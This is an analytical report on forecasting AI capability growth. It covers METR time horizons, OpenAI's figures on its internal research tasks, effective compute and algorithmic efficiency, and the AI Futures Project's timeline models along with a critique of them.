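OpenAI's two ranges are enough to draw METR's logistic line for each month. The midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 170 and 339 minutes, one doubling apart. In March the logits at these points were −1.21 and −1.90, so the logit fell by b = 0.69 over that doubling. The line reaches a logit of 0 at 1.21/0.69 = 1.74 doublings below 170 minutes, which gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes. The other values follow in the same way.

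| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope b | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These horizons and doubling times are calculated from OpenAI's percentages; OpenAI did not publish them. The 50% horizon grew by 1.39 doublings. The 80% horizon grew by 0.37 doublings, 1.02 fewer, because the slope was flatter.

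The 50% result is much safer than the 80% result, because the 50% horizon of 133 minutes is close to the two-to-four-hour range, whereas the 80% horizons of 13 and 16 minutes are three or four doublings below it. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time less than 8 months. If it had been 37%, the 80% horizon would have been under 10 minutes, shorter than in March. In both cases, the doubling time at 50% would have stayed between 4.8 and 5.3 months.

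The two lines also cross at about 8 minutes. Taken literally, they mean that OpenAI's agents got worse at tasks shorter than that. This is hard to believe, so the true curve is probably not straight for the shortest tasks.

Naam's analysis allows a rough check on the extrapolated October value of 16 minutes. He estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of the same length, but only after an adjustment that raised his estimate, so the extrapolated value is about right or somewhat too long. He also finds that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict if extended. This supports slow growth at 80% but does not establish the 19-month figure.

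### What OpenAI counted

These tasks are whatever OpenAI's researchers asked agents to do, rather than a fixed test. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

Success varies widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. For August to October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

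With October's slope, the difference between 79% and 25% is as large as the effect of making a task about 40 times longer. Some of the difference may be due to length, since OpenAI's breakdown mixes tasks of different lengths. But if the kind of work matters even half as much as these figures suggest, a change in the mix of tasks can look like progress. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on everything else. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half, overall success rises from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

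There is some reason to suspect such a shift. The first edition, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reported that agents' work on monitoring runs had increased notably between January and August. Monitoring could also explain the flatter slope. Watching a training run for six hours takes a person longer than watching one for two, but it need not be much harder, just as answering questions about a long video is not much harder than answering them about a short one. The more such tasks there are among the long ones, the weaker the link between length and difficulty. The shift could also have hidden progress if researchers gave agents harder work as they came to trust them.

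For the September edition, OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and used an AI agent to judge whether each had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. For example, if those were a fifth of all tasks, a reported success rate of 46% could mean a true rate anywhere from 37% to 57%. Tasks could count as successful even if a person had helped, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. The November edition describes tasks that agents completed on their own, and Naam reports that its method had changed, so the two editions' figures do not form one series.

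### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its Gemini Argon model. Naam reads it as showing 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes. The chart covers only one period, so it can't be used to estimate a doubling time.

He compares both companies' data with the 80% horizons that forecasters estimate from ECI scores, using about five ECI points per doubling. These estimates are 33 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 41 times Google's nine minutes. He concludes that the well-known charts are "badly misleading" about the present level and the future rate.

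These multiples imply estimates of about 9 hours for OpenAI's agents and 6 hours for Google's, both extrapolated rather than measured. METR measured 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The gap between METR's measurements and real work may therefore be smaller than the factor of 33 suggests, though the comparison is loose because the models and dates differ.

Context could account for much of the rest, since outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix issues in METR's own software. If OpenAI's times are those of a researcher who knows the project, 16 minutes would be 80 minutes to nearly 5 hours on METR's scale, and the factor of 33 would shrink to between about 2 and 7. Naam replies to this objection that people had estimated the effect of context at up to tenfold, which would still leave factors of about 3 and 4. OpenAI does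 not make clear whose time it estimated.

Researchers also give agents ambiguous or impossible requests, which can lower the measured 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If a tenth of the requests are impossible, an agent needs 89% success on the others to reach 80% overall. With October's slope, this divides the 80% horizon by almost three and the 50% horizon by only 1.4, compared with the horizons on the possible requests alone. If a fifth are impossible, no agent can exceed 80% at any task length. METR tries to remove impossible and unclear tasks from its set, so its data differ from data on researchers' requests even for the same agent.

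Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and for errors in the tools that agents use, and says the uncertainty does not change his conclusions much. The uncertainty has a larger effect on the estimated growth rate. If one request in ten was impossible in both March and October, the same two-point calculation shows the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks rising from 15 minutes to 26, which means it doubles in about 9 months instead of 19. A fairer comparison of levels would also need people's success rate on the same requests, since METR's testers often failed too.

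The argument about context does not support the claimed rate, because a constant factor does not affect growth. Naam's claim that the gap is widening therefore depends on the success level and on changes in what OpenAI's researchers delegated.

At 50% success, the evidence that AI is improving more slowly in real work than on METR's tasks is fairly weak. The real-work horizon of 133 minutes is about 18 times shorter than 40 hours, which is METR's "work week" for GPT-6 Astra read as a 50% horizon. The real-work horizon doubled in 5 months, compared with about 3.6 months for METR's recent trend, so the gap would take 13 months to double if both rates continued. At 80% success, the doubling time is 19 months in real work and the same 3.6 months on METR's tasks, so the gap would double in less than 5 months. METR wrote in 2025 that it did not know whether real tasks differ from benchmarks by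 a constant factor or in their rate of improvement. Seven months of data from one company, with a changing set of tasks, are not enough to settle this, but they make a difference in rate at high reliability more plausible than METR's own 80% results do.

An agent with a short 80% horizon can still be useful. In an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024, Infobae reports. Researchers were also asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers are what one would expect from people who can easily check an agent's work and discard what fails.

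### Tasks that need judgement

Much work does not come as a task with a clear end. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that tasks at work are often connected, that the goal may change, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good. Agents scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

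The update by Kinniment and colleagues in November 2026 included tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Neither result has a doubling time. The logistic formula needs some successes because the logit of 0% is minus infinity, and a growth ratio needs a starting value above zero. Having no successes also gives little indication of how far away the first one is. If a model had designed 20 evaluations and none was useful, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a 95% interval). The philosophical arguments are compared with human quality, not measured by task length. METR's findings therefore show low performance on these tasks, but not how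 fast it is improving.

Progress may be slower on tasks whose results can't be checked quickly. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check each answer immediately, but the value of a research direction may take months to become clear, so a developer has far fewer rewards to train on. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed METR's new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

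Some OpenAI researchers described a similar weakness, telling the company that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close review before anyone uses it at a larger scale. Pre-training researchers attributed all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring attributed every idea they named, for both models, to people.

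## How compute, efficiency and capability growth relate

Training compute for frontier language models doubles every 5.2 months, algorithmic efficiency doubles roughly every 7.6 months, and METR's time horizons have doubled every 4.3 months (131 days) since 2023. Doubling compute or efficiency need not double the time horizon, so these figures do not show that capability grows faster than compute.

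One can relate compute and efficiency to capability growth by combining the two into a single quantity, effective compute, and estimating how much the time horizon grows when effective compute doubles.

### Multiplying compute by efficiency

Effective compute is physical training compute C multiplied by A, the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date:

effective compute = A × C

If a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, using methods nine times as efficient as those of the reference date, the model's effective compute is 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer using the older methods would have needed that much compute to train an equally capable model.

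Because effective compute is a product, the yearly growth factors multiply and the rates of doubling add:

1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂

If physical compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Physical compute then doubles every 5.2 months and efficiency every 7.6 months. The two rates add, so effective compute doubles 1/5.2 + 1/7.6 = 0.32 times a month, or once every 3.1 months. Averaging the two doubling times would give 6.4 months, which is longer than the doubling time of physical compute alone.

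The multiplication assumes that a method that saves two-thirds of the compute in a small training run also saves two-thirds in a large one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability as much as 1% more compute only if this assumption holds. Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed it because they had too little data to test it, and noted that compute requirements might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments that the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale.

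### The horizon gained per doubling

If effective compute doubles every 3.1 months and horizons double every 4.3 months, horizons go through about 0.7 doublings (3.1/4.3) for each doubling of effective compute. That means the horizon grows by about 65% when effective compute doubles, and developers need about 2.6 times as much effective compute to double the horizon.

The result depends on the efficiency estimate. The table keeps compute at fivefold a year and the horizon's doubling time at 131 days.

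| Yearly efficiency gain | Doubling time of effective compute | Horizon doublings per doubling of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 months | 1.2 |
| 2.1-fold (extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.5 months | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 3.1 months | 0.7 |
| 6-fold (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | 2.4 months | 0.6 |
| 16-fold (MIRI's median for catch-up) | 1.9 months | 0.4 |

The faster the estimated efficiency growth, the less each doubling appears to lengthen horizons, because the same growth in horizons is spread over more doublings. The 16-fold figure is a poor choice here because it measures catch-up, whereas METR's trend follows the best models.

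The 0.7 figure also depends on the dates chosen. It falls to 0.5 with METR's 196-day doubling time since 2019 and rises to 1.05 with the 89-day doubling time since 2024. The worked example also combines figures from different periods, using compute growth since 2020, horizon growth since 2023, and an efficiency figure based on prices from April 2024 to November 2025.

The calculation also combines figures for different sets of models. The fivefold growth describes the largest training runs, but training compute for most of the best-performing models grew at most 1.55-fold a year in the two and a half years after GPT-4. Multiplying that by 3 for efficiency gives effective compute growth of at most 4.7-fold a year, so each doubling of effective compute comes with at least 1.3 doublings of the horizon. Including Epoch AI's rough tenfold gain from reasoning techniques, spread over the same years,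 brings the figure back to about 0.8.

### Comparing models built the same way

One can avoid assuming an efficiency rate by comparing models that differ in compute but share methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, 2025) did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted a common slope to the logarithms of horizon and compute, using 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute.

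The slope was 0.454, so doubling compute multiplied the horizon by 1.37. Because the Llama models all trained on the same text whatever their size, Whitfill and colleagues corrected this estimate by replacing each model's compute with the amount a well-balanced run would have needed to reach the same loss. They do not consider the evidence decisive, since it comes from only two model families and the line levels off slightly at the top.

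*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides another estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues related METR's horizon h to their capability score C:

ln h = 3.69 · C − 4.58

Their average k, the gain in C for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, is 0.168, which gives a slope of 3.69 × 0.168 = 0.62. Using each of their three Llama families separately gives slopes from 0.44 to 0.74. The lowest, from Llama 3.1, is close to the 0.454 found by Whitfill and colleagues, but this is weak confirmation because they also used Llama 3.1.

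The ECI suggests a higher figure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives an elasticity of about 6.5 from Epoch AI's work, with capability defined as e to the power of the ECI. The elasticity depends on the index's arbitrary unit, but it implies a gain of 6.5 × ln 2 ≈ 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute. Since a doubling of the horizon corresponds to about five points, each doubling of effective compute gives about 0.9 doublings of the horizon.

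These estimates conflict unless some of the growth rates change. At a slope of 0.454, effective compute growing 15-fold a year would double the horizon every 206 days, close to METR's trend since 2019 but much slower than 131 days. A 131-day doubling time would require effective compute to grow 70-fold a year, or a 14-fold gain in efficiency on top of fivefold growth in compute. At a slope of 0.62, a 4.5-fold efficiency gain would be enough. The most likely explanation is that efficiency in the broad sense, including post-training and longer reasoning, has improved more than threefold a year since 2023. The slope could also be too low for recent models, since neither Llama 3.1 nor Qwen 2.5 is a reasoning model.

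### Cheaper tasks and longer tasks

Effective compute counts better methods as a substitute for more compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI published in October 2026, instead distinguishes doing a fixed task more efficiently from doing longer tasks. Tadepalli asks whether AI could keep accelerating AI research if the numbers of chips and human researchers stayed fixed.

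In the standard economic model of research, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students could therefore outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and uses a model in which research consists of many tasks that all have to get done. If AI only becomes cheaper, the tasks it cannot do hold research back. If it only learns to do more tasks, each task gets less compute because the same chips have to cover more of them.

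"Efficiency" here means research output per unit of the compute used to run models, on tasks that AI can already do. Better work on the same task counts as efficiency too. "Capability" means the share of research work that AI can do at all. Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates growth in this share from METR's horizons. The calculation assumes that a model can do every task up to its horizon h and none beyond it, and that

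share of work left to people ∝ h^(−k)

With k = 1.31, AI takes over 1 − 2^(−1.31), or 60%, of the remaining work each time the horizon doubles. The paper uses the horizon to calculate how much work is automated, but does not model any effect of efficiency on the horizon.

Research keeps accelerating in this model if both of these ratios exceed 1:

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

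| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| g_ν, growth in efficiency | 0.92 (2.5-fold a year) | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| g_R, growth in research staff | 0.86 (2.4-fold a year) | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| g_h, growth in the 50% horizon | 1.93 (6.9-fold a year) | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| s, share of horizon growth due to algorithms | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| k, how quickly work thins out in longer tasks | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
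| σ, how easily one task can substitute for another | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

The growth rates use natural logarithms, so a doubling time of 131 days is a growth rate of 1.93 a year (ln 2 divided by 131/365). The share s removes the horizon growth that came from extra training compute, because the paper's question is what would happen without that extra compute.

The central values give efficiency returns of 1.07 and capability returns of 3.45. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from these ranges, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli does not regard the 49% figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust result.

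The conclusion therefore depends mainly on g_ν, which is a weighted average of four very different estimates. The estimate based on the falling cost of running open models, 1.17 a year, gets half the weight. Two estimates from training compute, 0.99 for language models and 0.92 for image recognition, get a sixth each. The last sixth goes to an estimate of only 0.09 a year, which covers the part of the gains found by Gundlach and colleagues that does not depend on scale. Without that estimate, the average would be 1.08 and the efficiency returns 1.26. With that estimate alone, the returns would be about 0.1, and no explosion could follow however fast horizons grew.

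The capability data is also weak, but there is more room for error. The value of k comes from 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers k to 0.52, so a doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work. METR also chose these tasks to test AI, so their lengths may not match the mix of work at an AI company. Models also fail at some tasks within their horizon. GPT-5, for example, repeatedly failed tasks near its own horizon.

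### Tracing the 46%

Tadepalli credits the 46% to Whitfill and colleagues, but calculated it by combining their estimate of algorithmic progress with a figure for compute from Epoch AI. Whitfill and colleagues had obtained their estimate by subtraction:

growth in efficiency = growth in horizon / 0.454 − growth in training compute

This gave 1.27 a year, or 3.5-fold. Epoch AI recommends four- to fivefold a year for the recent growth in training compute, and Tadepalli used 4.5. The share is then

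1.27 / (1.27 + ln 4.5) = 0.46

The 95% interval for the 1.27 estimate is 0.67 to 3.61, or about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. Across that interval, the share ranges from 31% to 71%.

The efficiency rate of 1.27 is inferred from the horizon growth that remains after subtracting the effect of training compute, so it includes better data, post-training, longer reasoning and any error in the slope of 0.454. It also appears to come from a slower trend than the one Tadepalli uses. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, a rate of 1.27 corresponds to a horizon that doubles every 201 days. Repeating the subtraction with the 131-day trend gives 1.93/0.454 − ln 4.5 = 2.75, and algorithms would then account for 65% of horizon growth instead of 46%.

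Tadepalli cross-checks the share against the capability scores of Ho, Denain and colleagues, which give 52%, and the pre-training estimate of Ho and colleagues, which gives 40%. Learning the exact share would remove only about 1% of the paper's uncertainty about an explosion, while learning the efficiency rate would remove 45%. The share matters much more for predicting how horizons would change if training compute grew more slowly.

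### Counting the same gain twice

A forecaster can count the same improvement twice, once as compute and once as efficiency. Assuming that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this growth alone raises the efficiency of modern transformers relative to older LSTM networks by about 63% a year. The compute an LSTM would need to match the transformers therefore grows about 6.7-fold a year (4.1 × 1.63).

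That product is correct as long as the LSTM remains the reference. But Whitfill and colleagues estimated their slope of 0.454 within families of transformers, where the benefit of larger runs already includes the growing advantage over LSTMs. Applying that slope to 6.7-fold growth instead of 4.1-fold would count the advantage twice and so overstate the number of horizon doublings by 35%.

The threefold gain in the worked example has a similar problem, because it is based on the falling cost of running open models. Developers can cut that cost by training a smaller model for longer or by distillation. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting running costs tenfold takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. Some of the threefold gain may therefore come from extra training compute, which would be counted twice when the gain is multiplied by the fivefold growth. The pre-training estimate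 by Ho and colleagues avoids this problem and gives nearly the same rate, but it only covers the period up to 2023.

### What a compute slowdown would do

If training compute doubled half as often, it would grow 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold. The effect on horizons would depend on whether algorithms kept improving at their old pace.

| Assumption about algorithms | Horizon doubling time, starting from 131 days |
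|---|---|
| They account for 65% of horizon growth and keep their pace | 159 days |
| They account for 46% and keep their pace | 179 days |
| They improve threefold a year, as in the worked example | 186 days |
| Their progress depends on compute and research staff | 238 days |
| Their progress depends on compute alone | 262 days |

The last two rows follow Whitfill and colleagues. In their main model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and the supply of compute limits how many they can run. If compute for experiments and for training grows half as fast, algorithmic progress and horizon growth eventually slow by half too. Adding research staff to the model reduces the slowdown to about 45%, if hiring continues at its old rate. If compute stopped growing, horizon growth in the main model would fade towards zero. If algorithms still improved threefold a year, however,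 the horizon would double about every 11 months.

Tadepalli's paper leaves out experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues treat compute as the only input to algorithmic research, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. If they are right, part of the 46% attributed to algorithms would also disappear when compute stopped growing. The scale-dependent gains found by Gundlach and colleagues support this, since developers need larger training runs to realise them.

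The slope may also change as horizons get longer. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates how much effective compute a given horizon requires, and allows each further doubling of the horizon to become easier or harder. Whitfill and colleagues tested the harder case by letting the slope fall as compute rises, which fitted their data slightly better than a constant slope. If compute growth slows from about 2028, as in OpenAI's spending projections, a one-week horizon arrives two years later than on the old trend with a constant slope, and seven years later with a falling slope.

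## From a doubling time to a forecast

A doubling time gives a date only when a forecaster adds a starting value and a target:

time to target = T × log₂(target / starting value)

T is the doubling time, and the logarithm is the number of doublings still to go.

Suppose the target is a 50% horizon of one work month, or 167 hours. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. The target is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. Reaching it takes 15 months if horizons double every four months and 27 months if they double every seven, which gives forecast dates of May 2027 and April 2028 respectively.

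Other measurements give other starting values, and each belongs to a different forecast.

| Starting value | What it measures | Doublings to 167 hours | Time at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (February 2026) | 50% success on METR's tasks | 3.8 | 15 months |
| 4 hours (April 2026) | 80% success on METR's tasks | 5.4 | 22 months |
| 133 minutes (October 2026) | 50% success on OpenAI's own research tasks | 6.2 | 25 months |
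| 16 minutes (October 2026) | 80% success on OpenAI's own research tasks | 9.3 | 37 months |

The 4-hour starting value is METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, as Naam reports it. Starting from 3.1 hours instead would make the wait 23 months. The two OpenAI values come from the calculation in the section on real work.

The 37-month forecast combines a starting level from real work with a doubling rate from a benchmark. OpenAI's percentages imply that the 80% horizon on its research tasks took about 19 months to double, and at that rate 9.3 doublings would take nearly 15 years. That rate is too uncertain to forecast from, but the 50% values are less uncertain. Starting from a 50% horizon of 133 minutes and doubling every five months, OpenAI's agents would reach a horizon of one work month in 31 months, or about May 2029. In this forecast, the starting level, doubling rate and target all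 refer to the same kind of work and the same success rate.

### Errors in the level and errors in the rate

An error in the starting value shifts the forecast date by the same number of doublings, however far away the target is. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings and would shift the date by just under five months at a four-month doubling time. An error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings, so it shifts the date more for more distant targets. The table starts from 12 hours and counts a work year as 2,000 hours.

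| Target | Doublings | T = 4 months | T = 5 months | First doubling 4 months, each later one 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work week (40 hours) | 1.7 | 7 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| Work month | 3.8 | 15 months | 19 months | 13 months |
| Work year | 7.4 | 30 months | 37 months | 22 months |
| Ten work years | 10.7 | 43 months | 54 months | 27 months |

A one-month error in the doubling time T shifts the forecast date by less than two months when the target is a work week, and by almost eleven months when it is ten work years. For targets beyond about two work months, this error shifts the date more than changing the starting value by a factor of 2.3 does.

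For nearer targets, the level is the larger source of uncertainty. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With T fixed at four months, the work month is 20 months away if the low end is right and 5 months away if the high end is right.

### Whether the rate stays constant

The formula assumes that T stays constant until the target is reached. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning quickly while that is a small part of the budget, but after that it can grow little faster than the whole budget. If growth had dropped from tenfold to threefold six months after Opus 4.6, the work-month target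 would be reached 22 months after that model's release instead of 14. The rate reported in November was still one doubling every 3.6 months, so there is no sign of such a slowdown yet.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the opposite. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of the models behind the scenario extrapolated METR's 80% horizons to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does the coding at a leading AI company far faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineers. The two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each gave a probability of roughly 40% to every doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

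The group's main argument is that task length is measured by how long a human takes, so an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length may have no finite time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI arrives at some date, growth in time horizons must have become faster than exponential before then. The group also argues that short tasks depend heavily on specific knowledge, while very long ones depend more on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. Those abilities carry over from one long task to another, so going from a horizon of 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less progress than going from one minute to two.

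If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

t = T₀ · (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

Solving for n and multiplying the starting horizon h₀ by 2ⁿ gives the horizon at time t:

h(t) = h₀ · (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The forecasters used h₀ = 15 minutes, T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, which makes the exponent about −6.6. When t reaches T₀/α, here 45 months, the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite.

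The last column of the table above uses the same curve with a four-month first doubling. Its forecast for a work month differs from steady doubling by only two months, but its forecast for ten work years differs by 16 months. Anyone forecasting a distant target therefore has to assume a shape for the curve, because METR's data are not yet enough to determine it.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist writing as titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that this curve had little support and that its assumptions determined the result.

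The time until the horizon becomes infinite, T₀/α, does not depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user changed the starting value in the group's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035. The change adds 36 doublings, which take 44 months on the 10% curve and leave one month for the horizon to grow from 15 minutes to infinity.

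The forecast depends heavily on α, but the original model fixed it at 10% with no uncertainty. The caption of a chart in *AI 2027* gave 15%, and at that value the curve would reach infinity in 30 months instead of 45. Lifland told titotal that the chart was meant to give a rough sense of the model and did not come from it.

titotal also found the supporting arguments weak. The forecasters had written that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. That agrees with a 10% reduction over about six doublings, but they had no measurement behind it. Language models learn from examples, and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long projects, so long tasks could equally well be harder for them. The faster growth of 2024 and 2025 could mean a new constant rate. Another of the arguments was that companies had begun to release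 models sooner after training. If so, older models were finished longer before their release dates than newer ones, and true progress was slower than the chart suggests. Lifland agreed to remove that argument.

When extended backwards, the median curve didn't match METR's earlier measurements, partly because the model had a separate component for AI speeding up AI research. That component applied to every curve, including the one labelled exponential, and implied that research in 2022 had run at 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI.

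To show how weakly the data constrain the forecast, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 points. The two fit almost equally well. The shortening-doubling curve, with α at 8.4%, gives an infinite time horizon before 2030. The other curve's growth rate rises more gently, and it gives a time horizon of a few months in 2030.

### The reply

The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding errors, and they traced the poor fit to the past mainly to a bug in the research speed-up. Lifland had put the speed-up at 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The code took the geometric mean for the halfway point:

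√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

He had meant to interpolate only the part above 1:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The intended version also stays above 1 when extended into the past. Fixing the bug moved the median by about nine months. That fix, corrections from another critic and some of the group's own changes together moved Lifland's median in this model from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

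They kept the curve and said they should have given it more weight. They also said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, not on the date. If the start is 7.5 minutes instead of 15, the first doubling should take 5 months instead of 4.5, and the curve then reaches infinity after 50 months instead of 45. This answers the nanosecond objection, and it also means that the starting value and the present doubling time cannot be chosen separately.

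The reply is less convincing on the size of α. Lifland based it mostly on the conceptual arguments and his own experience of coding, which suggested that doublings would become much easier at time horizons somewhere between weeks and months. By that standard the curve speeds up too early. The argument from infinite horizons does not help, because it does not establish when doublings begin to shorten. He accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, though he thinks this unlikely. For the group's next model he chose a median reduction of 8% per doubling.

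### Choosing the target

Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed much more about the target than about the curve. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of ten years on tasks like METR's, because those tasks are simpler than real work. Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. The two targets are 6.3 doublings apart, which is 25 months if each doubling takes four months.

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced the superhuman coder with the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* changed the main inputs.

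| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Present doubling time, Kokotajlo | 5.5 months | 4 months |
| Present doubling time, Lifland | 5.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 80% horizon required, Kokotajlo | 3 years | 1 year |
| Median date of the automated coder, Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| Median date of the automated coder, Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 |

The new doubling times reflect METR's enlarged task set and three new models that stayed on the fast trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, lowered the required horizon because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

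The simple formula shows roughly how much each of Kokotajlo's changes matters. From an 80% horizon of 4 hours, a target of three work years is 10.6 doublings away. Cutting T from 5.5 months to 4 brings the forecast forward by 16 months. Cutting the target to one work year removes 1.6 doublings and brings it forward by another 6 months. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the lower target brings it forward by little more than 2 months instead of 6, because the doublings it removes are the last and shortest.

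A year-long horizon may also be unnecessary. Cotra points out that people can rarely divide a one-hour debugging job among several workers, but usually split a project that takes months. If nearly every long project is a collection of tasks lasting a few weeks, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size, with some acting as managers. She doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But it could work for many software projects, for which the target would be about two work weeks, 4.6 doublings below a work year.

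### Forecasting the speed-up directly

By August 2026 the group regarded the target horizon as a serious weakness of its method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to estimate the date and gave the most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

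An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity that can meaningfully double is uplift minus 1. In its simplest form, the forecast is

time = T × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. Reaching the target therefore takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. These take 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028.

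This target is easier to defend than a time horizon, and the date depends less on it. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months. But the starting value is now hard to measure. The AI Futures Project cites an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff in which the average uplift was 4, while Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study of developers, is 1.04. With the other inputs unchanged, the automated coder would arrive after 13 months if the starting value is 4 and after 44 months if it is 1.04.

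The rate is uncertain too. Staff answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. The group lengthened this to three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who felt progress was slower.

The other new method extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose all the inputs. The group concedes that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

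### The update of November 2026

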